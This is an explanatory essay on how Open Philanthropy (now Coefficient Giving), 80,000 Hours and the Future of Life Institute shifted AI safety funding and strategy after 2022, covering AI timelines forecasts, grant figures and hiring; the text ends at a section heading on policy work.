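# How AI safety funders and field-building organizations changed strategy after 2022, and what beliefs the changes reflect

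## The organizations and where they stood in 2022

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. It includes technical research, work on laws and company policies, and recruiting and training people to do both. Philanthropy funds much of the field, so a few organizations have had a large influence on who works in it and on what. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advises very rich donors on where to give. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good through their work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) makes grants, convenes researchers and campaigns. All three changed strategy after 2022 and published their reasons.

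### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Each organization defines it slightly differently. For example, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* describes it as AI that can meet or exceed human capabilities across many tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at essentially all intellectual tasks.

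Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, preferred the term "transformative AI". In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined it roughly as AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on a system's effects and leaves open what the system is like inside. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that terms such as AGI imply that most of the concern should be about human-like or sufficiently general systems. A collection of narrower systems could transform an economy without being either.

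"Timelines" are probabilities for when advanced AI will arrive, and people call them short when much of the probability falls within a few years. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and acknowledged that claiming even a reasonable chance within several decades was very contentious. Even a 10% chance, though far from a prediction, can justify a large program of grants if the stakes are high and few others are paying attention.

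Field-building means bringing people, skills and organizations into AI safety, as opposed to doing the research or policy work itself. Open Philanthropy calls this "capacity building", which it describes in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as increasing the number of people who work on these risks and helping those who already do.

### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then Asana, which makes project-management software. Cari Tuna was a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2011 they set up a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away the vast majority of their wealth. Moskovitz and Tuna recall in *Our Story* that most people advised them to focus on their passions, but that this advice did not get them very far. They describe the turning point as an early conversation with Karnofsky, who had launched GiveWell, a charity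 evaluator, with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007.

The two pairs of founders began a joint project, GiveWell Labs, to look for good giving opportunities in any cause. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, became a separate company in 2017, and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019. It became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, a change it attributed to the growth of its work for donors other than Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Those donors supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025 before the announcement. By then, the organization had directed more than $4 billion in total.

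In 2022 Open Philanthropy chose the grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, or a related fund paid for nearly all of them. Forbes India reports that almost all of the couple's own giving still follows the recommendations of Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. A change in Open Philanthropy's grants may therefore reflect its staff's judgment or the couple's wealth, and outsiders can't always tell which.

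Open Philanthropy dates its first report on AI to 2015, the year it also made its first substantial grant in the area, $1,186,000 toward a research competition run by FLI. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. That September he published a more personal post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), which listed AI risk first. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had a program officer for the area, and Dewey (2017) wrote in *Potential risks from advanced AI* that it took up a lot of senior staff time.

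Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, according to Forbes India. In 2021, Moskovitz invested in the $124 million funding round of Anthropic, another AI developer. Tuna told the magazine that this was before it was obvious such companies would make money. The couple moved the Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

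### How the money is divided

A funder open to any cause has to compare things that are hard to compare. Karnofsky's example is helping people versus helping chickens. GiveWell estimated in 2016 that its top charity, which fights malaria, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. The comparison depends on how much a chicken's life counts, and better data on malaria won't settle that. If a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If chickens do not suffer in any way that matters, the campaigns do no good.

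*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favor a certain kind of giving. One worldview favors helping the global poor, another helping farm animals, and a third reducing global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Open Philanthropy's practice was to put significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

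The argument for spreading the money is partly arithmetic. Suppose a funder divides its budget into ten equal shares and chooses among ten worldviews. One share does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the others, and ten times the money in any one worldview achieves only twice the good. Putting all ten shares into the best worldview then does 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while putting one share into each does 5 + 9 = 14. Spreading the money is therefore better even for a funder who cares only about the expected total and doesn't mind the risk of achieving nothing.

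Karnofsky also argued that people with different values, if they had to agree on a rule before knowing which of them would be rich, might well agree that the rich one should fund everybody's most important causes up to a point. He added that a funder with staff in many areas can expand one of them quickly if its views change. He wrote that some worldview might look much stronger in ten years, and that Open Philanthropy would then be glad of the capacity it had built. That remark is relevant to what happened to the AI program after 2022.

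Karnofsky acknowledged that if one worldview points to opportunities that are orders of magnitude better than the rest, diminishing returns no longer justify funding the others. With the numbers above, this happens at a factor of nine. The allocation also depends on how much money an area can use. In 2016 he guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year, over a decade or so, could fund the best opportunities in an area such as AI risk, and that much more would bring sharply lower returns. A funder could keep the framework and still move money toward AI, either because AI had come to look better relative to everything else or because the field had grown enough to absorb more.

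Within each area, funders choose grants using a funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which they will still make a grant. For its global health work, Forbes India reports, Coefficient Giving wants each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. If the donor's fortune shrinks, the bar should rise, and some good grants will fall below it even though nobody thinks less of the work. AI safety has no unit as convenient as a year of healthy life, so its bar depends much more on judgment.

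### 80,000 Hours

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in 2011, around the end of their studies at Oxford, after a lecture on choosing a career led several people in the audience to change their plans. The name refers to the number of hours in a career of 40 years, working 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week. The organization is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. 80,000 Hours says its services include written guides, a podcast, a job board and individual advice, all free. Until April 2025 it was legally a project of Effective Ventures, an umbrella body for several groups in the movement.

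Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, as it is of the other organizations in this field. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts total donations by January 2026 at about £45 million, of which Coefficient Giving had supplied more than £20 million. The funder's contributions had passed $9.8 million by March 2022, according to *80,000 Hours*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum. *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising* explains that the organization sought $1.2 million in late 2023 to cover the last 20% of its general budget for nine months, after Open Philanthropy had covered the other 80%.

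The dates make it harder to attribute 80,000 Hours' views to that dependence. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and its donor list shows nothing from Open Philanthropy before 2017. During the 2023 fundraiser, its staff made a similar point to a skeptical reader, saying that their interest in longtermism (the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in deciding what to do now) began several years before the first grant. Still, the two organizations moved in the same circles and reached the same conclusion about AI in the same year, so the order of events doesn't show that 80,000 Hours reached its view independently.

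The 2016 ranking also shows that 80,000 Hours already considered AI important before it decided in 2025 to concentrate on AGI. The organization said so in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, adding that the effort it had put into AI had varied over time and across programs. Its individual advisers had already been prioritizing people interested in AI risk, while its podcast had continued to cover a variety of topics.

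### The Future of Life Institute

FLI began in 2014 with a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its five founders were Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre; Viktoriya Krakovna; and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* still lists all five on the board. FLI has received its income from a wider range of people than 80,000 Hours has. According to the EA Forum, it received about 1,500 donations between its founding and December 2022, along with $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also gave it a very large amount of cryptocurrency.

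The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began mostly by holding conferences and making grants. In January 2015 it brought AI developers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico, and the same year it opened a grant program for AI safety. *Our history*, FLI's own account, calls this the world's first peer-reviewed program of its kind. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to it. A 2017 conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for governing AI. FLI ran a second round of grants in 2018, specifically on AGI, and started a $25 million program in 2021 on existential risks, meaning the most extreme risks to life on earth.

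FLI campaigned throughout this period, though mostly about weapons. It mobilized scientists behind the UN treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons, and its 2017 short film about autonomous killer drones reached tens of millions of viewers. In August 2020 it launched a formal campaign on autonomous weapons. It worked more quietly on general-purpose AI, through an open letter to the European Commission in 2020 about future capabilities and Tegmark's testimony to the European Parliament in March 2022.

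Open Philanthropy had mixed feelings about this side of FLI. In 2016 it gave FLI $100,000 for general support and explained its reservations at some length. The Puerto Rico conference had impressed its staff, who thought it had led prominent people to take AI risk more seriously. They were much less sure of a planned campaign to discourage investment in nuclear weapons, because they expected only a weak link between stigma and policy. That doubt was about nuclear weapons and doesn't show what Open Philanthropy thought of campaigning in general. Still, Open Philanthropy liked FLI's work bringing experts together, while FLI already wanted to influence the public as well.

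### Charities and advocacy organizations

In the United States, how much a nonprofit may lobby depends on its tax status. Donations to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code are tax-deductible, but the charity may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates for office. An advocacy organization under section 501(c)(4) may lobby for its cause without limit, but donations to it are not deductible. Because lobbying means trying to influence particular legislation, a charity can publish a great deal of research on AI policy without coming near its limit.

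These rules helped shape Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that it would be a limited liability company because a private foundation would have had less freedom to spend staff time on non-charitable opportunities. In return, it gave up the tax deduction on its own running costs. Karnofsky still expected the vast majority of its recommendations to go to charities, but could imagine political contributions in some cases. 80,000 Hours is subject to charity law, so it cannot recommend particular parties or candidates to its readers.

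Moving from research or education into lobbying tends to mean losing tax deductions or going to the trouble of setting up a second organization. People who do it anyway presumably think that they can get laws passed and that those laws are worth the effort.

### The baseline

Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* by Alexander Berger, then its co-chief executive. Berger put the split of all funding through 2022 at roughly 70% for global health and wellbeing, a portfolio that includes farm animals, and 30% for the longtermist portfolio. He gave no total for AI, but the longtermist portfolio also covered pandemic preparedness and support for the effective altruism community, so AI's share of all funding must have been well under 30%. The AI grants he picked out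 went to Redwood Research for work on aligning AI systems, to the Center for a New American Security for policy work, and to several projects on understanding and aligning deep learning systems. Field-building money went to 80,000 Hours and to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses.

Open Philanthropy's available assets also lost almost half their value in 2022. Berger said that GiveWell's recommended charities received $350 million instead of the tentatively planned $500 million, and that Open Philanthropy had dropped a goal of tripling annual grants by 2025 and set no definite goal for 2024 or 2025. In the fall, Open Philanthropy decided to reconsider the split between its two portfolios because, according to Berger, the longtermist areas had matured enough to absorb more money and the losses had made every tradeoff more direct. Neither reason concerned the pace of AI, and the decision came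 before the AI boom of 2023.

80,000 Hours had 25 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of 2022, up from 14 two years earlier. Todd had stepped down as chief executive in May. Howie Lempel replaced him but went on leave when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November threw 80,000 Hours' parent organization into disorder. Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, published that year, was the longest and most detailed problem profile 80,000 Hours had ever produced. Yet when 80,000 Hours (2023) announced plans the following March to grow all four of its main programs, improve its advice and hire about 12 more people, it did not propose to drop causes other than AI.

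In March 2022, Wikipedia's article *Future of Life Institute* described FLI as focused mainly on AGI but also working on biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, through grants, education and policy advocacy. FLI had not yet asked AI companies to stop training larger models.

By the end of 2022, people at all three organizations had been worried about AI for at least six years, and had acted on that worry while continuing much other work. What did each organization change after that, and what must it have believed for the change to make sense?

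## What Open Philanthropy staff believed about AI timelines

Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate for transformative AI was Karnofsky's own judgment. Its researchers then studied the subject at length, and Karnofsky wrote in *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today*, on his blog Cold Takes, that they did this to inform Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking. Their dated reports are the best record of what staff believed before the strategy changed. The largest revision in that record came in August 2022, about three months before FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT.

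### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential of these reports between about May 2019 and July 2020 and posted it in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she put Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI in measurable terms, as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her method, known as biological anchors, estimates when a developer could afford to train such a system.

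Training a model means having it attempt a task and correcting it, an enormous number of times. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations. Cotra wanted to know how many operations a transformative model would need and when someone could afford them.

She first guessed the requirement from biology. In the main versions, she assumed a model that does about as much computation per second as a human brain. She used trends in existing AI to estimate how many examples a model of that size needs, then multiplied by how long each example takes, which she called the "horizon length". The horizon length makes a large difference, because a model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a research project might have to work for weeks before getting any. Her most demanding anchor was all the computation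 animal brains have done over the course of evolution.

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra then divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. This produced a probability distribution over the computation needed, given the methods of 2020.

The last step was to convert amounts of computation into dates. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computation required, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase the amount a developer can buy. The probability that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of the distribution below the amount a developer can buy that year.

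The forecast depends as much on how fast "effective" computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grows as on the biological estimate of how much is required. Suppose, to simplify, that the requirement is known to be a trillion times the computation that went into GPT-3. If effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, closing the gap takes about 22 years, until 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, that takes about 12 years, until 2032.

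The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's overall view at the time was similar, with about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of 2050.

Open Philanthropy also published a forecast that used no biology. It estimated the chance of AGI arriving soon from the fact that researchers had tried to build it for decades and had not succeeded by the end of 2020. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, and other assumptions that the author found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

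### Objections and replies

Karnofsky (2021) agreed with most of the criticisms of Cotra's biological anchors model, but thought it was still good for ruling out extreme views. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that nobody was likely to build transformative AI through the brute-force training Cotra had modeled, and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. Developers might struggle to find the right training data, or a breakthrough might make all that computation unnecessary. He put the probability of transformative AI at no less than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He could sympathize with an estimate of 25% or 75% for 2060, but had trouble seeing how someone could go outside that range.

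Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with much shorter timelines, objected in the comments. He expected that by 2036 AI would probably have brought the world to a point of no return, after which people could no longer avert a catastrophe. He argued that AI might master any of several dangerous tasks, each in several ways, so a long delay would require all of them to fail. Karnofsky replied that someone could have said the same in 1970 or 1990. He granted that models were now approaching the size of the human brain. But GPT-3 had been out for more than a year, he said, and apparently nobody had got it to do economically relevant work in anything like the way a person does. He didn't think this evidence supported a probability above 50% by 2036.

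Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, rejected Cotra's whole approach. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) opens with an imaginary conversation set in 1988, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec projects strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky didn't trust the biological anchors, and he expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. He thought Cotra's dates were too late but was reluctant to give his own distribution.

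In *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), an email published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Karnofsky compared the dispute to one among climate scientists. He wrote that climate scientists' arguments over details can depend on quantities nobody can estimate well, but that this is no reason to dismiss the ways they differ from conventional wisdom. The comparison helps answer readers who think the whole subject is silly, but does little to answer Yudkowsky, who departed further from conventional wisdom than Cotra did.

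The blogger Nostalgebraist made a more specific criticism, arguing that the elaborate model really depended on one or two inputs. He mainly meant the falling price of computation, but he also mentioned algorithmic progress. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source, a paper by Hernandez and Brown, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress on a transformative task would be slower, so she used a halving time of about two and a half years.

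This turned out to be the most serious mistake in the model. Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on a review by John Crox that compared the forecasts with data from 2020 to 2025. Algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, against the 30% that Cotra assumed. Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective computation had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Even Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted figure, about 68% a year, would have been far too low. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with correctly saying that the dates were too late, though the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared.

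The dispute started again in December 2025, when Yudkowsky asked people to show him where his account of Open Philanthropy's errors was wrong (*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, 2025). In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled adjusting Cotra's inputs at the time and getting a median of about 2030. Another answered that if the same spreadsheet can produce 2030 or 2050, people start from an intuition and choose numbers to fit it. That seems partly right, but with a model two people can at least see which input they disagree about, and in this case that input proved wrong.

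Cotra had expected faster progress than most outsiders did. In her 2020 report, she predicted training runs costing $1 billion in 2025. According to the same discussion, superforecasters (people selected for their record in forecasting tournaments) predicted in 2022 that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030.

### The revision of August 2022

Two years after finishing the report, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a probability of about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in her 2020 forecast) and 60% by 2050. She said the post cataloged gradual changes in her view and wasn't a response to any sharp one.

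Her main reason was that she had lowered her estimate of what a transformative model would need to do. In 2020 she had imagined that it would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. She now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. If people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, and AI made them ten times faster, they would need only one year. Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so the required model could be smaller.

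This also reduced the horizon length. Cotra had thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently, and that this would require training on long, expensive tasks. She had seen little evidence that such training was getting cheaper. But a model that writes code might speed up AI research without that ability, because programming offers plenty of data and quick feedback. She therefore put significant weight on the possibility that language models scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough.

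Other reasons concerned the inputs to AI development. In 2020 she had extended past trends in hardware, algorithms and spending without asking what drove them. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research, and AI itself to do part of that research. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020. Three corrections, by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, raised her estimate nearly tenfold.

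Only a small part of the revision came from watching AI improve. Progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters predicted. Cotra saw this as some reason for shorter timelines, but was unsure how much. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, which made her only modestly more confident because she had already assumed it would.

She also gave reasons for longer timelines, but considered them much weaker. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into valuable products, and a 2022 study of the Chinchilla model had found that larger models need more data than researchers had thought. She had assumed that a model ten times as large needed about six times as much data, but the study found that it needed ten times as much. Some readers thought she had this backwards, since the study showed how to get better results from a given amount of computation.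 Cotra's conclusion follows only if the model has to be a fixed size, about that of a brain, and one reader doubted that it does. Another pointed out that her new numbers implied a chance of almost 4% a year between 2036 and 2040 and then only 1% a year until 2050. She replied that spending on computation was growing too fast to last, so the chance per year would peak during the boom.

Cotra acknowledged social pressure in both directions. A large change of mind would make people doubt her earlier judgment, which gave her a reason to move too slowly. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and for two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long. These pressures make it harder to treat her revision as purely a response to evidence. She made it before ChatGPT's release and FTX's collapse, so it wasn't a response to either.

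### Davidson's model and the Worldviews Contest

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model of "takeoff speeds" about two months after ChatGPT came out. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a small part of human work to doing nearly all of it. Like Cotra, Davidson made computation the central quantity, so people call his model compute-centric. He added a feedback loop in which AI that can do some AI research speeds up that research, which produces AI that can do more of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the later data on computation and algorithms into Davidson's model, the date became 2030.

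Davidson's report was published after ChatGPT's release, but someone who helped build the model wrote in the LessWrong discussion that the basic version existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT came out. In August 2022, Cotra had thanked Davidson for working out how investment and research affect each other. His ten-year shift and hers therefore overlap and are not two separate changes of mind.

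In March 2023, Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to change its staff's views. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) asked for essays on the probability that AGI would arrive by 2043 and the probability that it would lead to an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The announcement defined AGI roughly as AI that developers can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at or below human cost.

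Open Philanthropy kept the judges anonymous but published the range of their probabilities, which was about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. The panel included both global health and longtermist staff. Seven months earlier, Cotra had given 50% for transformative AI by 2040, which was higher than any judge's probability for AGI by 2043. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since AI that can automate AI research could arrive before AI that can do nearly every valuable task. Still, there is no sign that her revision had become the common view.

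*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the contest drew 135 submissions. Six winners shared $225,000. Their essays were on the whole more skeptical of AI risk than the judges were, and some readers worried that Open Philanthropy was becoming complacent just as the problem was becoming urgent. Schukraft replied that the judges had looked for the best challenges to their own views and that the entries had not changed those views much.

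Yudkowsky later cited the results as evidence of bias, saying that all the money had predictably gone to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk when in reality timelines were shorter and risk was higher. Schukraft's reply doesn't fully answer this, because an essay arguing for AGI by 2030 would also have challenged the judges. But judges can reward an argument without believing it, so the prizes are weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy staff believed about timelines.

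### Whether there was a house view

Yudkowsky believes Open Philanthropy had an institutional view of AI timelines and risk, and that this view controlled its funding. He wrote that staff had told him in person that Cotra's timelines and a report by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%, represented the organization's view. They also told him that such views would decide whether his institute received funding. He wanted to know whether anyone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the risk had power over substantial grants before ChatGPT, and it didn't matter to him that colleagues were free to disagree.

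Someone familiar with the staff's thinking said in the LessWrong discussion that many staff members had median timelines under 30 years and put the risk from AI above 10%. Many also thought there were more chances to make a difference if timelines were short, and the commenter had the impression that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at that scenario. Another participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but feared that saying so would encourage others to build AI. A third person recalled on the EA Forum that people around the organization generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

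These recollections were offered years later in an argument about blame, but they fit staff's public statements fairly well. Schukraft told readers in 2023 not to think of Open Philanthropy as having a single view. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy there, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that "no single institutional view exists". He was discussing how dangerous superintelligence would be, and he had held his own view on that since 2010.

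Public evidence of staff timelines is thinner for 2025 and 2026 than for 2020 to 2023. Much of the December 2025 argument was about what people had believed before ChatGPT. Alexander guessed in 2026 that Cotra's timelines had moved even earlier than 2040. Not everyone's timelines had moved far, though. One participant in the EA Forum discussion, not identified as staff, still gave a median of about 2045 for transformative AI under Cotra's demanding definition.

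Yudkowsky has a point that a funder can tolerate every opinion and still act on one. Open Philanthropy paid for the forecasts to guide its grants, and said during the contest that its published work on AI broadly represented the judges' views. The staff seem to have shared a framework in which transformative AI within a few decades was likely enough to plan for. Within that framework, the highest probability on the panel was more than four times the lowest.

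It is risky to infer a program officer's AI timeline from a grant. An officer whose median estimate is 2050 may fund work that is useful only if AI arrives by 2030, because few others are preparing for that case or because it seems easier to influence. A colleague with a median of 2035 might approve the same grant. The grant mainly shows that someone with authority took the 2030 date seriously.

In her August 2022 post, Cotra wrote that shorter timelines should in theory favor moving money toward AI from areas such as pandemic preparedness. In practice this made no difference, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI but lacked the staff to find and evaluate enough grants.

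## How Open Philanthropy changed its AI grantmaking

Between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, mainly from AI and pandemics, grew more than sevenfold. The staff working on them only doubled, so each person was handling about three and a half times as much money. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, gave these figures as evidence that he had hired too slowly. The shortage of grantmakers that Cotra mentioned in August 2022 was therefore real, and it helps explain why Open Philanthropy added people before it added AI money.

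### How much went to AI

Open Philanthropy's annual reviews give total giving for 2022, 2023 and 2025, but not 2024. They give a figure for technical AI safety research only from 2024 on, and none for AI policy or field-building, so outsiders can't reliably split the money among the three. Some have tried to fill the gaps from the public grants database, but Berger explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors supplied about 15% of the funds in 2024. He was considering getting rid of the database.

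Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, which relies on an outside analysis, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023 at about $46 million, roughly 6% of the more than $750 million it gave that year. Longterm Wiki puts AI safety spending for 2017 to 2024 at $336 million out of $2.8 billion, or 12%.

Sources give three different figures for Open Philanthropy's funding of technical research in 2024. Berger first wrote that it had committed roughly $50 million. A year later, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gave $46 million. The 2023 figure is the same, but only by coincidence, since it is meant to cover all AI safety work. An analysis on LessWrong, quoted by Longterm Wiki, found only $28 million in the grants database. The most likely reason for this lower figure is that some grants are added to the database late or never.

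The 2025 total comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the website of Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. Its compiler added up the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly, and got $400 million in 226 grants. This total includes the broader fund's grants for work unrelated to AI, but leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving hasn't made public. There must be quite a few unpublished grants, since Coefficient Giving counts more than 200 grants in 2025 for technical research alone.

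| Year | All giving | AI spending | What the AI figure covers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over $650 million | No total in the annual review | | 38 hires in about a year |
| 2023 | Over $750 million | About $46 million | AI safety grants, by an outside count | About 110 (March 2024) |
| 2024 | About $670 million (inferred) | $46–50 million | Technical research only, by the funder's count | Nearly 150 at year's end |
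| 2025 | Over $1 billion | About $400 million | Public grants of two funds, by an outside count | No total in the annual letter |
| 2026 | No total yet | About $1 billion expected | Good Ventures money only, by the funder's forecast | About 70 on AI safety alone, by an outside estimate |

The AI column's figures for 2023 (6% of all giving) and 2025 (40%) are not directly comparable. A separate program handled field-building until November 2025, when Coefficient Giving divided that program's work between the two funds in the 2025 count. The 2025 figure therefore includes field-building money that the 2023 figure may well leave out.

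Spending on technical research can be compared more fairly, because the funder counted both years. It grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger wrote that all giving rose by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion, which implies around $670 million for 2024. On that estimate, technical research went from about 7% of all giving to a little under 16%. If the outside count for 2025 is roughly right, another $240 million or so went to policy, field-building and the two funds' other work.

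Grantees' announcements don't settle the matter either. FAR.AI, a research organization, reported more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, but *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving as one of several principal supporters, with Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some spending is also hard to classify. In 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). In making this offer, Coefficient Giving assumes that AI will soon matter a great deal, but little of the money will go toward preventing a catastrophe.

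### Hiring before spending

In 2022, Open Philanthropy began to find more of its grants through open calls. Until then, its staff had mostly relied on their own searches and contacts. Berger reported that the calls led to grants for scholarships, university group organizers and research on aligning deep learning systems. Then FTX collapsed, which eliminated another large funder of the same kind of work, and Open Philanthropy paused new commitments to its catastrophic-risk portfolio until early 2023.

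On 8 March 2023, Karnofsky went on leave as co-chief executive to work on AI safety directly. He planned to start with safety standards that, according to Open Philanthropy's newsletter, could prevent AI companies from deploying dangerous systems if the companies adopted them. ChatGPT's release about three months earlier may have affected the date of his leave, but the plan was older. Karnofsky, Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz had been discussing since 2018 how the organization would run without him, and they had been preparing this particular step for over a year.

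Berger became sole chief executive that July, while Karnofsky stayed on to work on AI strategy. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews*, and later joined Anthropic.

Writing standards is worthwhile only if companies have time to adopt them and will then either keep to them or be forced to by a government. Taking a job at Anthropic suggests a further belief, that someone inside a company building advanced AI can make it safer, but one man's career decision is weak evidence of what his former colleagues believed.

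Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy finished reviewing how to divide its money between global health and catastrophic risks. It set a goal of roughly doubling its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided it could do so without lowering its bar for grants, which it had raised after FTX collapsed. Berger assessed AI by the organization's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Continued rapid progress had raised his estimate of how much AI would change the world, though some colleagues had expected such progress all along. The risks now got plenty of attention in the news but still very little money from other philanthropists. Policy work looked more tractable than it had because governments were passing laws, holding summits and setting up AI safety institutes.

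The plan to double was less dramatic than it sounds, because Berger estimated that the set of grants that met Open Philanthropy's funding bar had been growing by about 50% a year, enough to double in about 1.7 years. He had some preliminary evidence that the growth was slowing. Even so, Open Philanthropy mainly needed people who could find and assess the grants.

In the fall of 2023, Open Philanthropy announced a joint hiring round for its catastrophic-risk teams, and by the following March it expected to make ten to fifteen hires. Berger wrote that grants in the area had not increased much in 2023 and that the expansion so far was mostly in staffing. He worried that too many of the new people would be junior. He had nearly missed the chance to hire Howie Lempel, the former chief executive of 80,000 Hours, but Luke Muehlhauser noticed that Lempel was thinking about his next job. Lempel returned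 to Open Philanthropy to manage all its catastrophic-risk work.

New grantmakers take time to have an effect. They have to learn the job and then find grantees, who have to hire people of their own. A funder convinced that it had only two years to act would probably have made larger grants with its existing staff. The hiring round fits a belief that AI was becoming urgent but that the work would still matter several years later.

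### Policy work and the fellows in Washington

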